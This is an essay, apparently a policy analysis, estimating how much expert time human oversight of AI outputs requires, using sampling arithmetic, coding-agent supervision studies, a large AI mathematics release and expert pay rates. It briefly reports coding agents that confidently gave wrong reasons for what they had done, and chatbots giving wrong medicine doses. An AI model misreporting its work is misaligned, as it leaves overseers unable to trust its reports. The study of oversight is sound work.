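Many requests, such as one for a birthday poem, may not need expert review. The available data on topics partly supports this. Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, examined usage files that OpenAI had compiled from a million consumer messages a month. In September 2026, writing made up 21.4% of requests, and images and other media 8.8%. Users can usually judge these results themselves, although writing includes translation, which they often can't judge. Help with programming, maths and data analysis had fallen to 4.6%, but this figure understates technical use because OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) excludes business accounts and the company's coding agent, Codex.

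The largest category, at 28.1%, was practical guidance, which includes how-to advice, tutoring, ideas, and health and fitness. Within this category, a person who follows instructions for unsticking a drawer will find out at once whether they work, but the parent with the paracetamol syrup may not find out that the advice was wrong until the child is ill.

Most outputs don't need expert review, as the objection says, but the calculation already allows for this. Reviewing all 4.3 billion outputs for five minutes each would take about 60 million experts on duty. Assuming that 99% need no expert reduces this to 600,000. For 1,000 employed experts to be enough, the share of outputs needing expertise would have to fall to one in 100,000.

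That seems too low given the evidence on what people ask. If only one health message in five needs an expert, health alone accounts for the whole 1%. People also use ChatGPT for work outside their own training, where they are less able to judge the result. Chin and Richmond (2026), in *Work at the Frontier*, found that 16.8% of work-related messages concerned tasks historically associated with another occupation. Among messages about tasks specific to some occupation, the share was 43.5%. In Rijo's data, 32.2% of consumer requests were about work. Multiplying that by 16.8% suggests that about 5% of all requests involve somebody else's occupation. This figure is rough because Chin and Richmond studied users in the United States, while Rijo's data is global.

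Not all of those users need help with checking. OpenAI's *How AI is expanding what people do at work* (2026) describes a marketer who troubleshoots a website without waiting for a developer, and who can presumably see whether the site loads afterwards. It also describes a small-business owner who has ChatGPT review a contract. The owner can't tell whether ChatGPT has missed a clause, and may not find out until there is a dispute. An estimate of 1% is therefore not obviously too high, though nobody has measured the share directly. Measuring it would require experts to examine a sample of ordinary conversations and judge whether each user could have spotted an error.

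Software has to find the 1%, as it did for the topic figures, because people can't read 4.3 billion messages a day. Sorting by subject will miss some dangerous cases. When OpenAI gave early testers a separate space for health, more than 70% of their health conversations still took place outside it, for instance while they were planning meals. If the software files such a conversation under cooking, no expert will review the answer.

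### Sampling needs fewer hours but can't stop a rare error

Kretschmer and colleagues accept that at this scale overseers can review only representative samples. The sample size they need depends on how rare the failures are.

Let *p* be the probability that an output contains a particular kind of failure, and suppose an expert reviews *n* outputs chosen at random. The chance that one output is free of the failure is 1 − *p*, so the chance that all *n* are free of it is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, the reviewers need to bring this down to 5%:

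(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*). The numerator is about −3.0, and for small *p* the denominator is very close to −*p*, so *n* is about 3/*p*.

A failure that occurs once in 1,000 outputs takes about 3,000 reviews to find, or 500 hours at ten minutes each. A failure that occurs once in 100,000 outputs takes 300,000 reviews, or 50,000 hours, which is about 38 years of work for one expert or one year for 38 experts. That would be a significant cost for a small company, but not for a large AI developer. The number of reviews needed doesn't depend on how many outputs the AI produces, so sampling doesn't become more expensive as use grows.

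By the same rule, if experts review a sample of 3,000 answers and find no failures, they can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about one in 1,000. A rate just under that would still mean almost 43,000 failures a day among 43 million daily answers that needed an expert.

The rule also assumes that the reviewer recognises every failure. The physicians in the dermatology experiment by Chanda and colleagues corrected only about a third of the AI's errors. If reviewers notice one failure in three, they need three times the sample, which raises the 50,000 hours to 150,000. False alarms add more work. At a failure rate of one in 100,000, a sample of 300,000 will contain about three failures. If reviewers also wrongly flag one good answer in 1,000, they will raise about 300 false alarms, and somebody will have to examine those too to find the three real failures.

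Finding one failure also takes far fewer reviews than measuring how often failures happen. To estimate the failure rate to within about 20%, reviewers need to see roughly 100 failures. At a rate of one in 100,000, that takes 10 million reviews, or 1.7 million hours. A developer who changes the model in the meantime may have to start again, because a sample from the old version is weak evidence about the new one.

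Kretschmer and colleagues conclude that human oversight is useful only against problems that arise systematically, and only if somebody recognises the pattern. Many of a chatbot's errors are likely to be systematic, so oversight can still be useful. A model that confuses two strengths of syrup will probably repeat the mistake whenever a similar question comes up, unlike a tired pharmacist, who may misread a label only once. One expert who discovers the model's mistake can protect every parent who asks later, provided that the developer corrects it. An hour spent sampling answers is therefore far more valuable than an hour spent approving a single one.

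Reviewers find the fault faster if they sample from the kind of output where it occurs. Suppose the model confuses the syrups in 3% of its answers about children's doses, and such answers make up one output in 100,000. Reviewers would need to check about 10 million outputs to find the fault if they sampled at random from all outputs, but about 100 if they sampled only from answers about children's doses. Choosing which outputs to review can therefore save more expert time than any plausible increase in reading speed, but someone first has to suspect that doses are a problem.

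Faulty answers keep going out while the audit runs. If one in 100,000 of 43 million daily answers is faulty, 430 faulty answers go out each day, or about 13,000 a month. Where one failure could kill someone, that is too many, so the company has to prevent the error or review each output before it takes effect.

### Breadth adds to the problem of volume

The totals so far treat experts as interchangeable. The US Department of Labor's occupational database, O*NET, divides American work into 923 occupations and 18,797 tasks. A chatbot can't do most of the physical tasks, but it can give advice on nearly all of them.

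Suppose a company's chatbot produces 600 outputs an hour that need expert review, and each review takes five minutes. That is 50 hours of work every hour, so 50 experts would be enough if each could review any output. But if the outputs are spread evenly over 200 fields and each expert covers only one, the company needs 200 experts to keep someone on duty in every field. Each field gets three outputs an hour, which take 15 minutes to review, so on average the experts have nothing to review for three-quarters of the time.

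This problem shrinks as volume grows. ChatGPT probably receives enough questions about common medicines to keep many pharmacists busy around the clock. The problem is worse for small providers, and for rare specialties at any provider. A provider could hold outputs until a specialist has a full queue, which works for an audit but not for a parent who needs an answer now.

Reviewers need to know the user's language as well as the subject. More than half of ChatGPT's active users now mainly use a language other than English, according to OpenAI's adoption figures. Uzbek, Kazakh and Burmese each have at least a million users and are among the fastest-growing languages by share. To review medical advice in Burmese, a provider needs people who both know medicine and read Burmese.

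Even testing, which needs far fewer expert hours than continuous oversight, does not yet cover most fields. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* matched 29 AI benchmarks to the tasks in O*NET. Only 208 of the 923 occupations had at least one task covered by five or more test prompts, including 12 of the 89 healthcare practitioner occupations. Lawyers' work was well covered, but the work of legal secretaries and court clerks hardly was. Mercor treats the results as provisional, since including more benchmarks would increase coverage. It also left out benchmarks that leading models have already mastered and those that only ask for answers or advice, so the map understates how much ordinary chatbot replies have been tested.

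### When supervisors can't investigate every report

Regulators and other supervisory bodies rely on people to report problems instead of reading outputs themselves, so they have far less to review. The OECD's AI incident monitor recorded about 20 incidents a month in 2018 and peaked at 844 a month in early 2024, according to Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca (2025), in *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models*. But each report can take much longer to investigate than a chatbot's answer takes to check, and the researchers expected more reports than supervisors could handle.

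They simulated a supervisor that receives an average of 42 reports a month: 25 from ordinary users, 12 from organised public efforts to find faults, and 5 from experts. Each report has values, in arbitrary units, for the effort needed to deal with it and the damage the problem could cause. It also has an "accessibility" score between 0 and 1 for how easily someone could run into the problem or exploit it. The supervisor observes the flow of reports for three months and then has enough capacity for half the average workload. The researchers ran the simulation 100 times for each of four policies.

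| Policy | How the supervisor chooses | Mean potential damage per processed report | Mean effort per processed report |
|---|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | By time of arrival | 181 | 8.6 |
| Random | By lot | 205 | 8.2 |
| Priority | Highest combination of damage and accessibility | 559 | 11.2 |
| Diversity | High priority, but spread across types of risk | 458 | 9.7 |

Dividing damage by effort gives about 50 units for priority, 47 for diversity, 25 for random choice and 21 for first come, first served. Priority is therefore a little over twice as good as first come, first served. Without that adjustment it looks three times as good, which exaggerates its advantage because the reports it selects take more effort and the supervisor gets through fewer of them. Diversity does almost as well as priority and covers more types of risk, so it is the more attractive policy if the supervisor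 isn't sure of its damage estimates.

The simulation is weaker evidence that supervisors will be overwhelmed. Unprocessed reports pile up because the researchers set capacity at half the workload. They also assumed that experts report more damaging problems than ordinary users do, so a policy that prioritises damage will favour experts. A test on more than 150,000 real ChatGPT conversations flagged as toxic showed a similar pattern, but the researchers calculated both damage and effort from a toxicity detector's scores, so a polite but wrong answer about a child's medicine would have scored close to zero.

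In the simulation, the supervisor also knows each report's damage and accessibility as soon as the report arrives. A real supervisor would have to read the report first, and Cebrian and colleagues acknowledge that scoring it may take specialised expertise. Some of the scarce hours would therefore go to deciding which reports to prioritise.

The researchers then let people respond to how the supervisor treated them. Sources became more willing to report when it processed their reports and less willing when it neglected them. Over time, experts reported more and the public reported less. Security problems became rarer, while problems with content moderation and user experience came back. The size of these effects depends on assumed parameters, but the mechanism is plausible. Parents who report wrong doses and never hear back will probably stop reporting them, and the supervisor could mistake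 the drop in reports for an improvement.

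## Mathematics and software, where checking lags behind production

The estimates above depend on assumed review times. Mathematics and software require fewer assumptions, because AI systems already produce more in these fields than experts have managed to check, and the experts have described how they cope. Both fields also have good tools for automatic checking, namely proof checkers and tests that compare a program's result with the one the developer wanted. So if experts still run short of time, a lack of tools is not the main reason.

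### 722 manuscripts at once

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. The manuscripts came from an unreleased model. OpenAI had given it about 4,000 problems, and nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI maths release*. According to Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, the model fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and solved special cases of another 27%. One of the papers is a 199-page proof that narrows down where the zeros of the Riemann zeta function can lie, which bears on how the prime numbers are spaced.

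Each result took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate cost between $100 and $1,000. At that price, the computing for all 372 results cost $37,000 to $372,000, plus whatever OpenAI spent on the problems the model failed to solve.

Checking the results takes much longer than three hours. In *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), the mathematician Henry Wilton names three problems on the list that matter to him, mentions at least ten more, and expects checking and digesting the proofs to take months. Melissa Lee writes in *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Information Age, 2026) that some long technical papers take years to review, although they probably spend much of that time waiting for a referee to start.

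If a specialist needs two working weeks per manuscript, checking the whole release would take 7,220 working days, or about 33 years of one person's work. The world's tens of thousands of research mathematicians could easily absorb this if each of them could check any paper, but they can't, so the work falls unevenly. Xiaolei Wu, another contributor to Proofs and Prompts, found almost all the major open problems in group theory in the section on that field. The few people who can referee those papers received them all on the same morning.

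On 7 October, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts because of a single sign error, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. By 10 October, 14 more had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues call normal for frontier mathematics. These 17 manuscripts make up 2.4% of the release, which is a minimum because it counts only errors found within four days.

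The sign error also shows why the papers are hard to divide among reviewers. One proof in the release, about which equations an algorithm can solve in fractions, depends on two of the release's other new results. A mathematician checking it by hand has to read three papers, possibly from different specialties. If reviewers have to choose, they should probably start with the papers that many others rely on.

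### What a machine-checked proof leaves for experts

Many of the manuscripts come with a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check a proof. The published figures differ, partly because they measure different things. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, reports that around 45% of the 722 papers came with some Lean code. For about 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code does not even state the paper's main theorem. Leech and colleagues put the share with a complete Lean certificate at 42%. *The Industrialization of Noise*, by the computer scientists DeMillo and Lipton (2026), gives OpenAI's figure as 162 machine-verified papers, which is 22% of the manuscripts but 44% of the 372 problems. The 42% and 44% figures roughly agree if both are shares of problems.

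None of the three withdrawn papers had Lean code. OpenAI had warned that some results without a formal version could have issues, so the papers without Lean code need a referee most.

Even when a Lean proof is complete, an expert has to confirm that the formal statement is the intended one. A Xena post gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* never equals *c*^*n* when *a*, *b* and *c* are positive whole numbers and *n* is at least 3. A short Lean version in the post looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. A mathematician who knows Lean would notice this quickly.

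The zeta function result needs only nine lines because Lean's main library, which human experts have checked, already defines the function. Other statements take far more work. A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond that library. The classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the building blocks of all finite groups, requires about 5,600 lines of definitions. An AI system from the company Axiom has proved it in Lean, but when the Xena post appeared, its author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the most exotic groups on the list. The post argues that the strongest evidence that the formal statement is correct is that the system could prove it. A wrong definition would presumably have made the theorem false and therefore unprovable.

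Choosing the right definition required experts long before AI. DeMillo and Lipton recall Euler's formula for solids with flat faces: corners minus edges plus faces equals 2. The formula holds for a cube (8 − 12 + 6 = 2), but not for a cube with a cube-shaped cavity inside, where the total is 4, or for a picture frame, where it is 0. Mathematicians took about a century to work out which solids the formula applies to.

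Reading the ordinary version of a paper doesn't reliably show what its Lean code proves. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) found in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* that many of the written and formal versions in OpenAI's release diverge "in subtle or significant ways". One manuscript proves a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but according to Xena its Lean code proves only a corollary. Xena had no reason to think the statements were wrong, but as of November 2026 nobody had checked them systematically.

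Experts also have to understand a result before they can do much with it. Avigad and colleagues call most of the write-ups impenetrable, and Lee reports that a senior colleague tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and would have put it "straight into the bin" as a journal editor. *A software infrastructure proposal for mathematical research with AI agents* (2026) cites the mathematician Terence Tao's observation that agents tend to write much longer proofs than people do and rarely find the rearrangements that would make them readable. The paper also expresses doubt that a community can be said to know a result that none of its members has read.

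The last job is to work out what is new in the result, where its ideas came from and what else they might be good for. Roman Sauer did some of this in his reaction for Proofs and Prompts. He recognised a technique from his own paper with Sabine Braun in the solutions to two problems that he thought "could not be farther apart". A proof checker would have accepted both solutions without revealing the connection.

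### Whether the release was worth the attention

DeMillo and Lipton argue that human attention is the scarce resource in mathematics. In 1979, they and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process of reading, criticising, simplifying and using its proof. They now add that when arguments take almost no effort to produce but still take a lot of work to judge, whoever publishes hundreds of them at once is making a claim on other people's time. They describe the release as a request that mathematicians become "unpaid, subservient content moderators" for a company.

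Others welcomed the results. Sauer called the two solutions "deeply creative", and Tim Santens, also in *Proofs and Prompts*, wrote that he had considered the zeta function result science fiction. But the Association for Human Mathematics complained that mathematicians had not asked for this work. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, replied by imagining G. H. Hardy making the same complaint to Ramanujan, the self-taught mathematician who sent him pages of strange new identities.

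These reactions conflict less than their tone suggests. Aaronson expects mathematicians to do "all sorts of new things" with the ideas, but only once they have understood them, and he takes this as a reason to keep human understanding central. Wilton, who cares about more than a dozen of the solved problems, thinks the release could hardly have been better designed to destroy the mathematical community. Nobody in this debate claims that experts have time to spare. They disagree about whether a correct proof has any value before somebody has understood it.

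DeMillo and Lipton think that it has almost none, since a machine-verified proof that nobody can read conveys only that the theorem is verified. That seems too pessimistic. Many theorems in number theory assume something about the zeros of the zeta function. Once somebody proves the assumption, mathematicians can use those theorems without it, whether or not they have read the 199 pages. DeMillo and Lipton reply that nobody goes through the literature deleting "if" clauses, but a mathematician can simply drop the condition when using the theorem. Avigad and colleagues give another example, OpenAI's earlier result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. They report that the written proof is mostly incomprehensible, but that the Lean version leaves little doubt that it is correct. The computer check has therefore saved referees a great deal of work, even if it has not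 improved their understanding of fluids.

Mathematicians have sometimes asked for machine checking of their own work. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) recounts how Peter Scholze challenged the community in December 2020 to verify a central theorem of his that he was unsure about. The machine-checked version was complete in July 2022. The paper concludes that DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis were right that accepting a proof is a social process but wrong about where it would lead.

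DeMillo and Lipton's proposal would make the producer do more of the work. An AI company would choose one theorem, submit an abstract to a meeting of the American Mathematical Society and send someone who can explain the proof and answer questions. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI promises better exposition in future releases. The company will also pay for workshops and conferences on AI-produced results. Clearer papers would save referees time. Workshops could draw more people in, but at first they would mostly compete for the same specialists.

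### How developers oversee coding agents

Software developers can't leave AI output unread as easily as mathematicians can, because they are often responsible for the product it goes into. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), all at Microsoft, interviewed 17 developers about how they supervise coding agents, which plan and carry out programming tasks on their own. The interviews took place in July and August 2025 and lasted about an hour each. Twelve developers worked at the same company. Thirteen had at least seven years of programming experience, and 16 used agents several times a week for their jobs.

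Oversight started before the agent wrote any code. Developers listed things it must never delete, wrote standing instructions, argued with it about the plan and split large tasks into small ones. They did this partly to have less to review and repair later. An estimate of oversight time that multiplies the number of outputs by minutes per review leaves out this preparation, although the reviews would presumably take longer without it.

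The developers rarely watched the agent work. Most never made a point of reading its reasoning, and those who looked mostly skimmed. They noticed trouble from indirect signs, such as a task taking unusually long. Since their tasks were small and quick, it was usually easier to wait for the result.

Most of the checking came afterwards, and its thoroughness depended on the stakes. One developer, who worked on a larger system, read and approved every line, because colleagues would make decisions that relied on his or her knowing exactly how the code worked. Another was happy to let the agent "run wild" on a prototype for a demonstration. When they had too much to read, the developers used four shortcuts:

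- They checked the agent's plan and assumed that it had followed the plan.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the code, the agent's explanations or its summary of the changes.
- They trusted the agent on subjects that they didn't know.

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these as necessary adaptations rather than laziness, but some are easier to defend than others. Relying on tests is reasonable if the tests are good, as several developers noted. Checking the plan instead of the code is riskier, because developers in the same study complained that agents went off on tangents or confidently gave wrong reasons for what they had done. The last shortcut removes expertise where the agent's work most needs it. One developer, who had not known the programming language Go a month earlier, released a feature written in it after reading every line and finding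 that the lines "looked legit". Although the developer was an expert programmer, this review was closer to a lay person's.

Review was also slower than the amount of code would suggest. Developers found an agent's code harder to follow than their own, and one spent quite a while understanding it just to change something like a font size. Whenever the agent fixed a mistake, developers felt they had to reread all the code in case the fix had changed something else.

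The study relied on developers' own accounts of their work and didn't measure how many errors their shortcuts let through. Participants came from the researchers' own contacts, and most worked at well-funded technology companies. Agents that take on longer tasks would leave more code to review at the end, and leaving them unwatched would be riskier.

### The laboratories' own figures

Two AI companies have published figures about their own staff, who are probably among the most practised users of coding agents. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that about 88% of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, even though AI wrote most of its production code. This figure measures how often changes needed that involvement, not how often people checked them. It also doesn't show whether the total time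 people spend on the work is rising or falling. If agents made ten times as many changes and the share that needed a person fell by half, people would be involved in five times as many changes as before.

The share of Anthropic's agent sessions that went to "meta work" rose from 10% to 22% over six months, according to Neely (2026), in *Human oversight wears out the overseer (Marek Kowalkiewicz)*, who relays Kowalkiewicz's account of a company report. Meta work includes managing other agents, writing standing instructions, building monitors and checking output.

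That is a steep rise, but in the share of agent sessions, not of people's working hours. The share rises when an engineer has one agent check another, even though this may save the engineer time. Neely also warns that one company's internal data is a weak basis for a general rule. The figure is evidence that supervision takes a growing share of the work, but it is weaker evidence that people are doing the extra supervision.

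### Fields without proof checkers or tests

In both fields, experts still have work to do after automatic checking, but they check different things. In mathematics, they check the formal statement instead of the steps of the proof. One developer in the Microsoft study thought that people could stop reading code altogether if the tests were good enough, provided that humans reviewed the tests and took full responsibility for them. Experts would then have to judge whether the tests check for the right behavior, which can't be determined by running them.

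Tests are also weaker than proofs, because a test covers only the cases that somebody thought to include, while a Lean proof about all whole numbers covers every one. Most professions have no check as strong as either. A lawyer can't run a contract to see whether it will hold up in court. Even within mathematics, a lack of automatic checks limits what people can evaluate. The organisers of Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* collection of open problems look for problems whose solutions a computer can verify, because judging research papers is labour-intensive and error-prone even for humans. The pilot set leans towards combinatorics and number theory, where they found the most problems of this kind.

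Other fields may not all have larger backlogs. A pharmacist can check a dose in a minute, and a question about a syrup dose won't produce a 199-page manuscript, however much computing is used. Mathematics and software may also have been the first fields to receive large volumes of AI work because their automatic checks let developers train models on a huge number of problems without paying a person to mark each answer. AI systems may be slower to produce expert work in bulk in fields that lack such checks.

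A proof can wait a year for a referee without hurting anyone, and a developer can usually hold back a change until somebody has read it, but a parent with a feverish child can't wait for an expert to check an AI's answer. An unchecked medical answer may therefore do more harm than an unchecked proof, even if the answer would have taken far less time to check.

Many fields have partial checks. A chatbot company could have pharmacists write a table of safe doses by weight, and a program could compare every answer with it. That would catch wrong doses in millions of answers, but it would not catch the chatbot's failure to ask what other medicines someone takes, unless a pharmacist had thought to add a check for that.

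## What an hour of expert oversight costs

Kretschmer and colleagues' third premise is that using experts as overseers will have a large opportunity cost. A pharmacist who spends an hour checking a chatbot's answers might otherwise have dispensed medicines, trained a colleague or gone home early. The opportunity cost is only the most valuable of these, since she couldn't have done all three.

The opportunity cost of an expert's hour can differ greatly from the wage. If a hospital pays a physician the same to read AI answers as to see patients, moving her to AI answers leaves the payroll unchanged, but some patients go unseen. The wage can also exceed the opportunity cost. A pharmacist waiting for customers on a quiet night shift gives up almost nothing by checking a few answers, although the pharmacy pays her full wage.

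The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021) for the AI Act defines compliance costs as the investments and expenses that businesses and citizens face in meeting a rule's substantive obligations. It counts the cost as zero for a company that already does what the rule requires. A hospital whose physicians checked every AI output before the Act would have no compliance cost for that checking, but it would still take time that those physicians could spend with patients.

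### When checking is worth more than seeing patients

Suppose a physician can see three patients an hour and each consultation is worth 100, in whatever currency. An hour of her time then has an opportunity cost of 300. In the same hour she could check 12 AI answers at five minutes each. If 1% of the answers are wrong and she catches 60% of the wrong ones, she catches

12 × 0.01 × 0.6 = 0.072 errors an hour,

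or about one every 14 hours. For the checking to be worth as much as the consultations, each error she catches must avert harm of 300 / 0.072, or about 4,170. If only 0.1% of the answers are wrong, the figure is about 41,700.

Let *V* be the value of the expert's hour in its best other use, *n* the number of answers she can check in an hour, *e* the share of those answers that are wrong, and *c* the share of wrong answers she catches. The break-even harm per error is *V* / (*n* × *e* × *c*).

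The number of answers per hour can be much lower than 12. *GDPval* (2025) compares AI models with professionals on realistic work tasks. Experts took an average of 109 minutes to grade a piece of AI work the first time they saw the task, at a cost of $86 based on median wages. That is about 0.55 pieces of work an hour. The table keeps the value of the physician's hour at 300 and changes the other factors.

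| Case | Outputs checked an hour | Share wrong | Share of errors caught | Errors caught an hour | Harm each must avert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic example | 12 | 1% | 60% | 0.072 | 4,170 |
| More accurate AI | 12 | 0.1% | 60% | 0.0072 | 41,700 |
| Physician misses more | 12 | 1% | 33% | 0.04 | 7,500 |
| Only risky answers checked | 12 | 10% | 60% | 0.72 | 420 |
| Long documents | 0.55 | 10% | 60% | 0.033 | 9,080 |

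An average harm of 4,170 per error is high for health answers in general, because many errors are as minor as an outdated brand name, but it isn't high for answers about children's doses. If one wrong dose in ten put a child in hospital, at a total cost of 50,000, the average harm would be 5,000. That is more than 4,170, so the physician should check the answers.

The calculation leaves out the right answers she spoils. If she wrongly changes one right answer in 100, she spoils about 0.12 an hour, more than the number of errors she catches. Her hour can still be worthwhile if the spoiled answers do little harm, for instance if they send a few parents to a doctor unnecessarily. The calculation also counts each error only once. If the developer fixes the fault she reports, and the fix prevents 100 similar errors, the break-even harm falls from 4,170 to about 42 per error.

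An organisation can use the same formula to decide when to stop checking. If an uncaught error does 10,000 of harm on average, the physician's hour is better spent with patients once the error rate falls below 300 / (12 × 0.6 × 10,000), or about 0.42%. But the organisation has to know that the rate is that low. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a paper on measuring the time that AI saves, recommends backing any claim that a task needs no review with about 3/*q* audits that find no errors, where *q* is the error rate below which skipping review is acceptable. The same rule gives the size of a sampling audit. Here it requires 720 audits, or 1,200 if the physician notices only 60% of errors. The 1,200 audits would take her 100 hours, with an opportunity cost of 30,000. That is reasonable for a system that answers thousands of patients, but not for one that a small clinic uses twice a week.

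Guessing the error rate takes less effort but is risky. In an experiment in the same paper, reviewers checked drafts of which 30% were defective. When they had the true rate, they looked up the underlying facts at least once in all 40 reviews. When they were told the rate was 3%, they looked up nothing in 29 of 40. The false figure saved 21 minutes of checking per draft but led to 135 minutes of extra work later, because more defects got through and each took 600 minutes to fix. Skipping the checks would have saved time overall only if a defect took less than about 95 minutes to fix. The reviewers were apparently language models, so the experiment is weak evidence of how physicians behave, but a hospital could do the same calculation for its own staff.

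### Whether checking uses up the time saved

Companies usually adopt AI to save skilled people's time, but overseeing it uses up some of the time saved. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), a paper on policing, argues that overseeing general-purpose AI uses up nearly all of it. A narrow tool does one technical job, and the officer decides whether its output makes sense in a wider context. A general-purpose system automates the officer's own analysis, so checking it properly means doing the analysis again. The paper calls it "incoherent" to expect both the productivity of automating an analysis and the safety of human judgment over it.

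That is true when checking takes as long as doing the work, but checking is often faster. *GDPval* considers an expert who reviews a model's first attempt and does the task herself if the attempt isn't good enough. If the task takes her *H* minutes, the review takes *R* minutes, and the attempt is good enough with probability *w*, she spends *R* + (1 − *w*)*H* minutes on average with the model and *H* without it, ignoring the model's running time. The model therefore saves time only if *wH* is greater than *R*. If the review takes 109 minutes and the model succeeds half the time, it saves time only on tasks that would take her more than 218 minutes. If it succeeds 80% of the time, the threshold is 136 minutes.

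A model can raise productivity even when experts review its work, if the tasks are long and the model usually gets them right. But *GDPval* found that the savings from using a model shrink once review and rework are included, and a manager who has promised the full savings will be tempted to cut the review.

### What AI developers pay for expert judgment

Most buyers in the active market for expert judgment about AI output use it to train and test models. Mercor, a San Francisco company that recruits professionals for AI developers, is one of the largest intermediaries. It pays around 30,000 people by the hour, including lawyers, doctors, cooks and osteopaths, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026).

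Most experts earn far less than $1,000 an hour. In October 2026, recruiters were offering $400 an hour to civil rights attorneys, $170 to specialists in condensed matter physics and up to $120 to software engineers, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). A Mercor listing described by CBS News offered up to $350 for psychiatric expertise. Mercor's average that October was $110, according to EconoTimes' *AI Training Listings Offer Civil Rights Attorneys Up to $400 an Hour*. Generalists get about half that; Mercor's *Generalist (Must own MacBook)* listing offers $50 to $60.

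The highest rates are a poor guide to typical ones. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* tracks the public job boards of AI training platforms and calculates each platform's median advertised rate. The table shows which platforms had the lowest and highest medians in four fields in early December 2026.

| Field | Lowest platform median | Highest platform median | Platforms compared |
|---|---|---|---|
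| Medicine and nursing | $37 | $180 | 15 |
| Law | $20 | $141 | 11 |
| Finance and accounting | $18 | $180 | 17 |
| Software and IT | $30 | $110 | 18 |

Some platforms recruit in countries with lower wages, which may explain part of the spread. But even among roles open to US residents, the medians for law, medicine and finance combined ranged from $24 to $300.

At Mercor's average of $110 an hour, a five-minute review costs about $9. By the earlier estimate, 43 million ChatGPT answers a day might need an expert. Reviewing them all would cost about $394 million a day, or $144 billion a year, which no company could afford. The 50,000 hours of sampling needed to find a failure that occurs once in 100,000 answers would cost $5.5 million.

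### Why these rates are a poor proxy for the price of oversight

The experts in this market mostly help train and test models rather than oversee their use. *Mathematics Domain Expert*, another Mercor listing on jobRxiv, recruits senior mathematicians to review model outputs, write reference proofs and design benchmarks. A developer can use one good reference proof to train a model that millions of people will use, and may pay more for the work as a result. A hospital that wants an expert to check the day's answers gets much less value from each hour, so for this reason the training rates may overstate what oversight would cost.

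Other differences raise the cost of oversight. Mercor's generalists work remotely for 10 to 20 hours a week, on their own schedule, and a project can end early. A chatbot that gives medical advice at three in the morning needs a pharmacist on duty then, paid even while she waits for questions. If experts in a rare field are idle three-quarters of the time they are paid for, a five-minute review at $110 an hour costs about $37 instead of $9.

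An overseer also takes on responsibility. A pharmacist who approves a wrong dose may have to explain herself to a court, whereas a contractor who grades a test answer wrongly has made the training data slightly worse. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that whoever hires an expert verifier is paying for someone to bear the risk of the outcome, not for "inspection minutes". In its model, the cost of verification rises with the expert's wage and with how long it takes to find out whether the output was right. A parent finds out within hours or days whether a dose was safe, but a flaw in a will may not come to light for thirty years. The paper predicts that companies will use experts where failure is expensive for them, as in healthcare or finance, and go without them where verification costs more than the company has budgeted.

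The published rates are also what contractors are offered, which may differ from what they earn. EconoTimes cautions that the listings don't show how common specialist assignments are or how steadily contractors can find paid work. It mentions a radiologist who earned about as much in one hour as another contractor earned in a week.

Even a perfect record of wages would not show the opportunity cost to society. A doctor who accepts $110 for an hour of AI work probably had no other use for the hour that she valued more, but she may not have counted the benefit to patients she would have treated. Bloomberg Law's *Getting Paid to Teach AI to Take Your Job* (2026) mentions a hospital paediatrician who does 10 hours of AI work a week. If a doctor like her does this after her shifts, she gives up rest and her patients lose little. If she drops a shift to do it, children wait longer to see a doctor,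 and her hourly rate doesn't reflect that.

### The Commission's estimate buys about 195 hours a year

In 2021 the Commission estimated that human oversight would cost the user of a high-risk system €5,000 to €8,000 a year, or "around 0.1 FTE" (a tenth of a full-time job). The draft Act used "user" for what the law now calls a deployer.

*Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021), prepared for the Commission, provides the underlying figures. The total of €7,764 consists of €6,400 for a tenth of a data scientist's year, €500 for software, and €864 for staff to spend 27 hours, at €32 an hour, on hiring, software upgrades and training.

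Elsewhere the study counts a full-time year as 1,950 hours (260 days of 7.5 hours). A tenth of that is 195 hours a year, or 45 minutes per working day. If each review takes five minutes, the overseer can check nine outputs a day.

A data scientist can notice that a system's behaviour has changed, but not that it has recommended the wrong syrup. The same money would buy fewer hours of a domain expert's time. At the study's exchange rate of €0.85 to the dollar, Mercor's average of $110 an hour is about €94, so €6,400 a year pays for 68 hours, enough to check about three outputs per working day. At the $400 an hour that recruiters offered civil rights attorneys, it pays for 19 hours.

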